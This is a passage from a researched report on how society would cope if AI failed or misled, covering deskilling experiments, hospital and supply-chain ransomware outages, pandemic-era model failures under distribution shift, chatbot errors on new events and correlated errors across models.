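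Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran larger trials on simpler tasks for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

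Part of that gap was probably an artifact. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who couldn't do fractions could solve three with AI but not without it. In the second experiment they tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with AI users solving 71% of the final problems and people without AI solving 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The losses were concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, AI users scored 76% and people without AI scored 89%.

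### From minutes to years

Liu and colleagues were probably measuring effort more than skill, since people don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working without AI feel harder. Participants also received the same pay whatever they answered, so they had much less reason to keep trying than a nurse in a blackout would. The researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have worn off within the hour. It might also build up over years of daily use, but the experiments cannot show which.

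The coding trial is somewhat better evidence about long-term effects, because a developer who didn't learn Trio during the session still doesn't know it afterward. But someone who worked with the library for a year would meet the same concepts hundreds of times, and could learn them gradually even while using AI. The gap after one session might therefore close or widen over time.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data cannot establish whether people are losing skills to AI. AI companies' usage records show what people do with AI but not what they could do without it. Experiments measure unaided ability, but only in narrow groups and settings. Fan proposes linking usage records, with users' consent, to independent tests of their ability, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. Until someone does this on a large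 scale, the evidence won't support claims that AI is, or isn't, deskilling whole professions.

If newcomers stop learning to work without AI, the loss will spread as fast as a profession replaces its people. Suppose careers last 35 years, people join at a steady rate, and everyone who joins from now on learns only with AI. After about 17 years, half the workforce would lack the unaided skill. Older colleagues could cover for younger ones in an emergency and teach them afterwards, but fewer of them would remain each year. The loss would be slow to appear and also slow to reverse, because new trainees would need years of practice and teachers who still know the work. Experts whose skills have faded can recover them more easily, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

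### When an organization forgets

An organization can lose its fallback faster than its people lose their skills, because it only has to cut a position or stop updating a manual. Nothing goes visibly wrong while the automation works.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a loss of skill at a Finnish IT firm with almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade, the firm had used specialized software to account for its fixed assets, such as equipment. The software calculated how much value each asset lost every year and handled the related tax reporting. In 2015, managers decided to replace it with a general accounting system that did not automate this work. The accountants had to do the calculations themselves, typically in a spreadsheet, and found that they had lost some of the expertise they needed. When the researchers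 interviewed them, starting in November 2016, the accountants were unhappy with the decision and thought mistakes were likely, a serious worry because accountants can be legally liable for errors in tax reports.

This is a single case based on interviews, with no test of the accountants' skill before or after the change. Some of the trouble may have come from the extra work rather than from lost skill. Staff did find ways to cope, but conditions were gentler than in a disaster. Managers chose when to make the change, the accountants still had computers, and the company that sold the old software still employed people who understood the process. A hospital that lost its AI in an earthquake would have to relearn the work with none of these advantages and with more patients than usual.

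The case also shows why managers may not notice the problem in time. The accounts were correct while the software was running, so managers could not tell from them whether the accountants could have produced them alone. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes such erosion as self-reinforcing, because people who rely on a system practice less and so have more reason to rely on it. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that switching off an AI system does not bring back the abilities it displaced. That argument is conceptual and has little measurement behind it, but the Finnish case is consistent with it.

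Recovery time depends on what was lost. A company can reprint a manual in a day if it kept a copy. Replacing equipment may take months, and replacing experienced staff may take years if other employers have also let theirs go.

### When assistance teaches

The best evidence against deskilling comes from a study of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. An AI system that suggested replies during customer chats raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by about 15%. The gain was 36% for the least skilled fifth, while the most skilled got no faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents with the AI worked as fast after two months as agents without it did after eight to ten months.

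They also seem to have learned from it, since during outages they still worked faster than they had before using it. The benefit was larger for those who had used it longer and for those who followed its suggestions more closely. If they had simply come to depend on it, the heaviest users would have slowed down most.

Programmers who relied most on AI learned least, so heavy use cannot explain the difference between the support agents and the programmers. The support agents had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it, and they ignored more than half. They then saw how the customer responded, and similar problems kept coming up. The programmers who delegated everything got working code whether or not they had read it. People seem to learn more when AI shows them good work that they still have to judge than when it gives them a finished result. Liu and colleagues' comparison of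 hints and answers suggests the same, as does an earlier trial they cite. In that trial, high school students who practiced math with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version that tutored them instead of just answering reduced the harm.

The support study offers less reassurance about disasters, because the support workers only had to do routine work during an outage, and the AI had helped them practice that. Bainbridge was concerned about the rare cases that routine work no longer prepares anyone for. The workers' learning also depended on their staying in the conversation with customers. Companies are moving towards AI agents that deal with customers by themselves, which leaves staff with nothing to read or judge.

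Reliability has a similar drawback. Bainbridge observed that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of practice, so the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. AI services still fail often enough to give people some practice working without them. In Wu's registry, OpenAI and Anthropic each had problems about 5% of the time. As vendors become more reliable, or as customers learn to switch to a second vendor within seconds, people will spend less time working without AI and will be less prepared for an outage that affects every vendor at once.

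## What happened when hospitals and supply chains lost their computers?

There is little evidence about hospitals that lose only their AI, but many hospitals have lost all their computers at once. The usual cause is ransomware, malicious software that scrambles an organization's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. These attacks show how well people manage when they suddenly have to use a fallback, and attacks on hospitals also give some idea of how many patients die as a result.

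### What stops, and what staff do instead

On 13 October 2021, ransomware locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed Israeli hospital that serves about half a million people. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) describes the next eight weeks. At first, staff did not know who had an appointment that day, and the wards had no list of the patients in their beds.

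The most widespread loss was access to patients' records. Doctors could no longer look up earlier diagnoses, operations or test results. The hospital gave each ward a laptop with a mobile connection to a national database of patient histories, and plugged printers directly into the laptops. Within two or three days, staff had Word templates for admissions, follow-up notes and discharge letters.

The laboratory could still test blood, but it could not send results to the wards by computer. Nurses labeled tubes by hand, someone carried them to the laboratory, and technicians phoned the results back. This was slow, so doctors ordered only critical tests. The blood bank had lost its record of returning patients' blood types. Giving a patient the wrong blood type can be fatal, so the hospital gave as few transfusions as it could.

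Scanners kept working, but radiologists could not view the images remotely or compare them with older ones. Staff photographed the screens with their phones. Doctors wrote drug orders by hand. Prescribing software normally checks each order for allergies and dangerous combinations, and in many hospitals it also unlocks the cabinet where the drug is kept. When orders are on paper, a pharmacist or nurse has to make those checks, often without the patient's history.

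Ambulance crews took people with mild and moderate injuries elsewhere, and the hospital postponed all elective procedures. Over the period, emergency visits averaged 2,084 a week, 16% fewer than in the same weeks of 2019, and surgeries fell by 41%. The numbers of births and heart catheterizations, which often can't wait, did not change significantly. The comparison is rough because 2021 was a pandemic year and 2019 was not. The laboratory system came back in the first week after the attack, the image archive in the second, the full records in the fourth and email in the eighth.

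As part of its fallback, the hospital put senior doctors where patients arrived, to judge who could do without a test or a bed. That works only if the hospital has doctors who can manage with less information than usual, an ability that long reliance on AI might weaken.

### How many patients die

The best evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which linked a database of American ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. It found that the number of patients at an attacked hospital fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, deaths rose by 34–38%.

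To get the second figure, the researchers compared patients who were in the hospital on the day of the attack with patients admitted in the previous five weeks whose stay had already ended. The people still in bed on any given day are sicker on average, so this gap would exist without an attack. The researchers therefore subtracted the same gap at hospitals that were not under attack:

Effect of attack = gap at attacked hospitals − gap at comparison hospitals

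The researchers mainly compared the attacked hospitals with similar hospitals in the same state but a different local market, which excluded neighbors that had taken in diverted patients. As a check, they also compared them with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, because attackers might pick weaker hospitals. The attacked hospitals did have a higher death rate in 2019, at 3.1% against 2.7%.

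The appendix reports an average death rate of 37.4 per thousand patients in the main comparison and 36.4 in the alternative one. Neprash and colleagues estimate that the attacks added 12.7 deaths per thousand in the first and 14.0 in the second. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals that together span about 4 to 23 extra deaths per thousand.

The absolute numbers are a better guide than the 34–38%, which measures the extra deaths against the death rate of all patients in the data. At the comparison hospitals, the death rate was 21 to 28 per thousand higher for patients still in the hospital than for patients whose stay had ended, so the normal death rate for those still in the hospital was probably around 60 per thousand. The attacks increased deaths by roughly 20–25% relative to that rate.

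The estimate has also changed between versions. In an earlier manuscript, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay reported a rise of 7.7 deaths per thousand, or 21%, in the main comparison and 36% in the alternative one. The 21% rise was not quite statistically significant. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) gave a range of 20–35%. The lower figure probably changed because the researchers chose comparison hospitals more carefully, since adjusting for patients' age and health hardly affects the published estimate.

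These percentages are based on few deaths. In 2023 the researchers estimated that attacks had killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients in six years. At the rates they used then, that implies only about 5,500 patients were in a hospital when an attack on it began. The data also leave out younger patients, who are less likely to die, and older people with private Medicare plans.

McGlave and colleagues found a rise in deaths inside the hospital but no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, which makes the first result harder to interpret. Some of the patients may have been close to death already. A hospital without computers might be slower to send such patients home or to a hospice, so more of them would die in the hospital without more of them dying overall. Alternatively, the 30-day measure may be too noisy to show the effect.

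Even so, other details of the earlier manuscript are consistent with real harm. Deaths rose more, by 13 to 19 per thousand, in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care. They rose less, by 4 to 5 per thousand, among patients admitted during the first week of an attack, perhaps because hospitals could choose whom to admit. The number of clinicians at work did not change, but revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%, which suggests that the problem was missing information and slower care rather than a shortage of staff.

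English data from the WannaCry attack of May 2017 seem to conflict with the American data, but they could easily have missed a rise in deaths at infected hospitals. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found 6% fewer admissions at these hospitals and no difference in deaths. But it counted only deaths in emergency departments, of which there were 310 in all of England that week. It did not count deaths among patients on the wards, who were the ones at risk in the American data.

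*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, by contrast, reports that English hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017. Such indexes usually set the expected number of deaths at 100. Deaths would have had to more than quadruple during one bad week to raise the year's total by 7%, and hospitals would have noticed that. Other differences between the affected hospitals and the rest probably explain the gap.

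### The help of neighbors

An attacked hospital can send patients away because other hospitals still work. McGlave and colleagues found that ambulance arrivals fell by 26% at attacked hospitals, while total emergency visits in the surrounding area did not change. Nearby hospitals must have taken in almost everyone who was sent away. In the published appendix, deaths among patients already at those nearby hospitals rose by at most 2 per thousand, which could be chance.

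Other studies suggest that nearby hospitals do feel some strain. In California, emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose by up to 7.1%, peaking in the third week, according to *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware*. AlgeriaTech's *The Line Has Been Crossed* describes a study of a 2021 attack on a San Diego hospital group. During the attack, the share of patients at neighboring hospitals who survived an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest with good brain function fell from 40.0% to 4.5%. The study covered only a few dozen cardiac arrests, so the outcomes of a handful of patients could account for much of the drop.

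How much other hospitals can help also depends on distance. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) shows that attacks disrupt rural and urban hospitals to a similar degree, but that the nearest unaffected hospital is four to seven times farther away from rural hospitals. In New Hampshire, Monadnock Community Hospital began diverting ambulances on 9 November 2026 after a cyber incident and was still doing so in early December. By then, Cheshire Medical Center had asked ambulance crews to take less urgent patients elsewhere too, according to EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026).

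A region may also have only one hospital of a certain kind. EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026) reported on an attack that October at a New Mexico hospital. Other hospitals could take its ambulances, but it was the only one in the state with the highest rating for treating severe injuries.

### When many hospitals fail together

The WannaCry ransomware spread to organizations across England within hours, through a Windows flaw that many of them had not fixed. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that it disrupted 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run England's public hospitals and related services. The ransomware locked devices at only 34 of those trusts. Most of the other 46 had shut down their own systems as a precaution or shared systems with an infected trust. Officials estimated that the health service canceled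 about 19,500 appointments, including at least 139 for patients with suspected cancer.

Emergency care mostly continued. Of the 25 infected trusts that ran acute hospitals, 20 kept treating urgent patients throughout the first weekend, and five diverted some of theirs. But the attack was short, because a security researcher found a way to stop it on the first evening. The government had a plan for cyberattacks but had never rehearsed it locally, so at first nobody knew who was in charge, and some trusts reported the attack to the police. Email was down, so staff coordinated over WhatsApp, which worked well because the phone network was unaffected.

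A shutdown in Ireland in May 2021 was closer to a wide disaster because it affected 54 acute hospitals at once. The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, switched off all its computer systems after criminals got into its network. Radiotherapy stopped at the HSE's five centers, and over half the country's hospitals canceled at least some outpatient appointments. A month after the attack, about half the software applications were working again. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE commissioned, describes a recovery that took more than four months. It would have taken longer if the attackers had not released the decryption key after six days.

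PwC concluded that the services that still kept paper records were arguably the best able to carry on. Ireland had been slow to computerize, which helped in this case. The HSE had emergency plans for storms, pandemics and terrorist attacks, all of which bring in more patients, but it had assumed that computers and other infrastructure would keep working during these emergencies.

The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 disrupted hospitals without touching their own computers. Change is a clearinghouse, a company that passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and it handled about 15 billion transactions a year. When its owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected Change's systems, pharmacists could not check whether a patient's insurance would pay for a drug, and hospitals stopped receiving much of their income. In an American Hospital Association survey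 of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorize treatment, and about two-thirds found it difficult to switch to another clearinghouse. Many of the hospitals had little reason to think about Change until it failed, and they could easily come to depend in the same way on an AI model inside a supplier's software.

In July 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to download the repair, so technicians had to fix them by hand. Researchers who scanned hospitals' internet-facing services found disruptions at 759 American hospitals, about a third of those they examined. Patients or their doctors relied directly on 239 of the 1,098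 affected services, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*.

CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed that these hospitals used its software, and noted that Microsoft's cloud had a separate outage at about the same time. The exact share of disruptions caused by CrowdStrike's update is therefore uncertain. But vendors also update AI models for all their customers at once, so a bad update to a widely used model could reach as many hospitals just as quickly.

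### Supply chains on paper

Companies that move goods have kept a surprising amount of their business going by hand. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya wiped computers across Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping line. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum the following January that the company had rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that volume fell by only 20% over that time. Staff took bookings through private email accounts and WhatsApp and tracked them in spreadsheets.

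If everything Maersk did normally went through its computers, then in the formula for lost service s is 1, f is 0.8 and T is 10 days, which gives a loss of two days of normal volume. The 80% is an executive's summary rather than a careful measurement, and some of Maersk's port terminals did much worse. Luck also shortened T. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that the attack destroyed every copy of the data that controlled access to Maersk's network except one in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had taken its machine offline.

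United Natural Foods (UNFI), the main distributor for the American grocery chain Whole Foods, shut down its network on 6 June 2025 after finding an intruder. Deliveries nearly stopped at first, and some stores had empty shelves. Staff then began to process orders by hand, and by 26 June the company had restored its main ordering and invoicing systems. It later estimated that the attack had reduced its sales by $350–400 million. UNFI normally sells about $600 million of goods a week, so this was about a fifth of its usual sales over three weeks. The losses were heavier in the first week, and a short interruption like that matters more for fresh food than for goods that keep.

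Ransomware took down the Japanese brewer Asahi's domestic ordering and shipping systems on 29 September 2025, and the company did not start to restore electronic ordering until December. In the meantime, employees took orders by phone and fax and visited some customers in person. In October, beer sales were still over 90% of their level a year before, but soft drink sales were only about 60%. One likely reason is that Asahi could concentrate on a few popular beers, whereas a soft drinks business has many more combinations of products and delivery points to track on paper.

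Asahi's customers, like UNFI's, could order from other suppliers, but the industry as a whole did not have much spare capacity. Asahi's rivals received so many extra orders that some limited their own shipments.

At all three companies, the goods, trucks and ships were undamaged, and people could still walk into a warehouse and find a pallet. That is much harder in a warehouse laid out for robots, where software may put items wherever there is space and hold the only record of their locations. The 80% figure comes from businesses that had computerized their orders but not yet automated most of the physical work.

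### How well the comparison fits AI

In most of these cases, unaffected neighbors helped, but they might not be able to if a wide disaster took away AI. If all the hospitals in a region lose the same systems, the 17–24% of patients who would normally go elsewhere have to stay, go without care or travel very far. None of the American mortality estimates describe that situation. Ireland's case does in part, but the country had working electricity and phones, help from the army and no sudden increase in injured or sick people.

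The other is staff who remember the old way of working. Fewer than 10% of American hospitals had even a basic electronic records system in 2008, and more than 80% had one by 2015. Many of the doctors and nurses in the ransomware studies had therefore started their careers on paper, but most people entering those professions now do not. The same could happen with AI within a decade or two. Falling back from AI is easier in one way, because a doctor who loses an AI system can return to ordinary software, which colleagues in other departments may still use every day.

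In another respect, the comparison overstates the danger. Ransomware cuts doctors off from facts about a patient, such as a blood type or an allergy, that skill cannot replace. Most clinical AI only advises, so a doctor who loses it still has the record, the scan and the laboratory result, and can reach the same conclusion more slowly. A hospital that lost only its AI today would therefore probably suffer far fewer than the 13 or 14 extra deaths per thousand linked to ransomware. A disaster that cut off a hospital's cloud services might also cut off its records, in which case the ransomware figures would be a better estimate.

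Hospitals would still miss some AI tools. The most urgent are probably those that check stroke patients' brain scans for blocked arteries and alert the specialists who can remove the clot. In a randomized trial at four Houston-area stroke centers, published in 2023, such software cut the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by about 11 minutes. Those minutes matter because brain tissue dies quickly during a stroke, but hospitals without the software do the same work by phone.

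How much a hospital would lose without its software for warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, depends on the product. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used American model in 2021, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so staff would lose little if a tool like that failed. Losing the software that writes visit notes would matter most in a disaster, when staff would have more patients and typing the notes themselves would leave less time for them.

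The largest losses would come at hospitals that have used AI to manage with fewer people. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 80,000 women, AI cut the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44%, and they found at least as many cancers. A clinic that reduced its staff to match would have only 56% of the radiologists it needed on the day the AI stopped. Most screening can wait a few weeks without much harm, but a hospital that made the same cut for emergency scans would need some way to get radiologists back within hours.

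## Would AI still give sound advice in a pandemic or another unfamiliar crisis?

Even when every data center is running normally, AI can fail by giving bad advice about a situation unlike anything in its training data. It may be weeks before anyone notices, whereas hospital staff soon know they have to use the fallback when ransomware locks their computers.

### How distribution shift works

Developers fit a model to past cases, and it works well on new cases that resemble them. Distribution shift is a change that makes the new cases different. A pandemic causes this in two ways. It changes the mix of cases, as when a hospital fills with patients with a new disease. It also changes what symptoms indicate, so that, for example, a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now usually comes from a virus.

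A model can become less accurate without becoming less confident. Software that warns of sepsis, for example, combines a patient's temperature, pulse and test results into a risk score, using weights that its developers fitted to earlier patients. Unless they add a separate test, the software does not check whether current patients resemble the earlier ones.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis. The software sends alerts for 40 of them and false alarms for 50 of the other patients, so 9% of patients set off an alert and 44% of alerts are correct. Then a new virus infects 300 of the patients without sepsis. It gives them a fever and a fast pulse, and 130 of them set off an alert. If nothing else changes, about 20% of patients now set off an alert, and only 20% of alerts are correct, even though the risk scores look just as high as before.

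### What happened in 2020

COVID-19 was close to a natural experiment because it changed patterns of illness, shopping and electricity use within weeks, while existing AI systems stayed the same at first.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, the product that did badly in the University of Michigan's test. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases and three weeks after, the number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

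Part of that rise came from canceled elective surgery, which left the hospitals with sicker patients on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients is only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day were new. The study did not measure accuracy, so these may have been false alarms, as in the example above, or correct, since many COVID-19 patients were gravely ill. Even correct alerts could mislead, because many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had complained about how many there were.

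Electricity forecasts went wrong faster. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that forecasts of French demand are usually off by about 1%, but were off by about 5% in the first weeks of lockdown. The models kept predicting ordinary weekdays when demand looked more like a Saturday's, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) finds that day-ahead forecasts in California were 5.39% too high in April 2020, compared with 1.28% a year earlier. By then Californians had been at home for about a month and staff had already adjusted the forecasts. But German forecasts were no worse than usual, so the larger errors were not inevitable.

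Obst and colleagues, who work for the French utility EDF, later tested fixes on the recorded data. A model that updated as new readings came in cut the average error in the first month from 4.8% to 2.7%. Using data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, cut the error on the first two days by about a third. But if left uncorrected, the Italian adjustment made later forecasts worse, because demand recovered sooner in Italy. The end of a lockdown is a second distribution shift, and *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) shows that year-ahead forecasts made during the spring lockdown stayed too low long after demand recovered.

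The grocery delivery company Instacart used a model to predict which items stores would have in stock. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March 2020, as shoppers stockpiled toilet paper and eggs. Engineers retrained it on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three. By June its accuracy was back to about 85%. A retail software executive told Smith, in *Revisiting AI's role in retail*, that other companies had to turn off their forecasting AI.

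Researchers also rushed to build new AI for the pandemic, with worse results. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, examined 61 studies of models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest scans, and found none of the models fit for clinical use. Many had reported accuracies around 90% or higher. But some studies used scans of children as the comparison group, so a model could score well just by telling children from adults. Only 13 studies tested their model on data from a separate source, and one of those mistakenly included training data in the test. These failures came from bad data and hurried methods rather than distribution shift, but both problems arise because good data on a new disease do not exist at the start, when doctors most want the model. Nine months into 2020,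 nobody had fixed this, and doctors went on using laboratory tests and their own reading of the scans.

People seem to have corrected AI systems faster when they could soon see that a prediction was wrong. Instacart's shoppers reported the same day whether they had found an item, and grid operators can compare forecast and actual demand every half hour. Staff can't check a sepsis alert that quickly, so Michigan relied on nurses with enough experience to notice that something was wrong. Hospitals could lose that safeguard if their staff had only ever worked with the alerts.

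### Chatbots and events after their training

The systems that failed in 2020 each did one narrow job, and engineers had to retrain them. A general-purpose model is more flexible. A chatbot can apply a new guideline as soon as a doctor pastes it in, and most chatbots can search the web for events after their training data ends. In principle this makes up for much of what is missing from their training data, but the chatbot has to run the search and find reliable pages.

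In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, a journalist at Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The AI search engine Perplexity suggested that the question came from misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot avoided the mistake, as Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. When researchers at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). The model had almost certainly not been retrained in between, so its first answer was probably wrong because the software had not triggered a search. Searches take time and computing power, and chatbots do not run one for every question. A vendor short of computing capacity in a crisis might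 run fewer searches, just when old information is most misleading.

Chatbots also give unsafe advice when they can search the web. *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in May 2026 with search switched on, using 52 questions about mpox, a viral disease that causes a rash. At least three of five clinicians judged 31 of the 312 answers (about 10%) unsafe, and every chatbot gave at least four unsafe answers. The main fault in six of the 31 was unverified information about a particular place or time, such as an estimate of local cases given without asking which country the user was in. The researchers did not repeat the test with search off, so it does not show how much search helped. The questions were probably easier than those a new pandemic would raise, because mpox had been in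 the news since 2022 and there was plenty of official guidance.

Chatbots do well on settled facts. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) tested four of them on 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination, and they got between 86% and 98% right. They seem to be worse at recognizing the limits of their knowledge. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, off-the-shelf models recognized that a diagnosis was uncertain only about 5% of the time. Extra training raised this to 47%, even for diseases left out of that training, though the models still diagnosed only 26–29% of those diseases correctly. These models were fairly small and well behind today's best, so the figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is now.

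The web pages a chatbot finds may also be false. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* describes how scientists posted findings in 2024 about bixonimania, an eye condition they had invented, and named the University of Fellowship of the Ring as a funder. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reported that chatbots went on to describe the condition as real. People also publish misleading pages for commercial reasons. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes six chatbots that directed people with questions about autism or Alzheimer's disease to potentially misleading claims by private clinics. In the first weeks of a pandemic, few reliable pages exist to outweigh the false or misleading ones.

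Mistakes like these could take longer to correct than the sepsis alerts did. The nurses in Michigan worked for the organization that could switch off the alerts. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that when a chatbot's advice harms a member of the public, no record exists outside the company and the user has no way to report the harm.

### When different models make the same mistake

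A cautious planner might ask several models and compare the answers. This works if their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of 15 independent models that are each right 75% of the time will be right 98% of the time.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models from different companies. If people switch to better models, they may therefore get fewer wrong answers,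 but more people may get the same ones.

These figures overstate the problem somewhat. Many questions have one tempting wrong answer that people would also pick, so models that err should be expected to agree more often than if they picked at random. Answer keys also contain errors, and two models that both answer such a question correctly are counted as making the same mistake. But a more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), also found that models often err together. Models that missed a legal question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

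If hospitals relied on similar AI models in a pandemic, their mistakes would be correlated, which would change the pattern of harm more than the average amount. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 5% chance of choosing the wrong treatment for a new disease. If they decide independently, about five will get it wrong, and someone will notice that their patients are doing worse. If all 100 follow similar models, there may be a 5% chance that every hospital gets it wrong, and then there would be no other hospital to compare them with. Doctors also make shared mistakes without AI. In the spring of 2020, hospitals in many countries gave COVID-19 patients hydroxychloroquine, until a large British trial found in June that it did not help. Once someone finds an error in a shared model, though, its developer can correct it for everyone at once.

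A second opinion is most useful when it comes from a different kind of source. The French forecasting tests included a deliberately crude model that treated every day as a Saturday. Alone, it did worse than the standard model, with an error of 6.1% in the first month of lockdown. But its forecasts were too low when the others were too high, so adding it to the combined forecast cut the error from 3.0% to 2.5%. A doctor who has not seen the AI's answer could offset the AI's errors in a similar way.

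### Strain on the AI services themselves

A pandemic leaves buildings and cables intact, so it should weaken AI services more slowly than other disasters. But they can still fail during one, because illness keeps technicians at home while demand for computing rises. Chen, Yang and Zhang list frontline crews' health and long-term supply chains among the challenges for electric utilities in 2020, and data centers need crews and spare parts too. If a third of a data center's technicians are absent and equipment breaks at the usual rate, each remaining technician has 50% more repairs to do. Servers can run for a long time without anyone touching them, but broken ones accumulate, and replacement parts may arrive late.

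In a crisis, rising demand would strain AI services sooner than delayed repairs would. In March 2020, Microsoft limited new cloud customers' usage to keep capacity for existing customers and emergency services. Even in ordinary times, excess demand causes some AI outages. Data centers largely coped with COVID-19, which rarely killed people of working age. A deadlier disease that made staff unwilling to come in would be a harder test, and no one has evidence on how long AI services would keep running in that case.

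### How AI could make a pandemic smaller

AI may also help to stop an outbreak before it gets that far. Etien Luc Koua, of the World Health Organization's Africa office, credits epidemic intelligence with cutting the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two, according to ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026). Not all of that gain is due to AI, because epidemic intelligence also includes people collecting and checking reports. If cases double every three days, a response that starts five days sooner faces an outbreak about a third of the size. In October, WHO (2026) set a goal of detecting new threats within 24 hours everywhere by 2030. The plan relies partly on AI, according to Down To Earth's *WHO pandemic hub aims to detect new outbreaks within 24 hours* (2026). In *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains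 essential* (2026), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that AI can combine scattered outbreak reports faster than people can, but the Centre still wants human oversight.

AI that tracks outbreaks needs constant new data. *ARIES* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that makes up for outdated training data by retrieving reports from the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) lists case reports, news, social media and genetic data among the inputs that language models use to forecast epidemics. If clinics run out of tests, or overworked officials stop filing reports, these systems will underestimate the outbreak. Mobile phone data, which Chen, Yang and Zhang used to correct electricity forecasts, would disappear in a long power cut. Diagnostic AI has a similar weakness, because it needs reliable scans or test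 results from patients who have already had the new disease.

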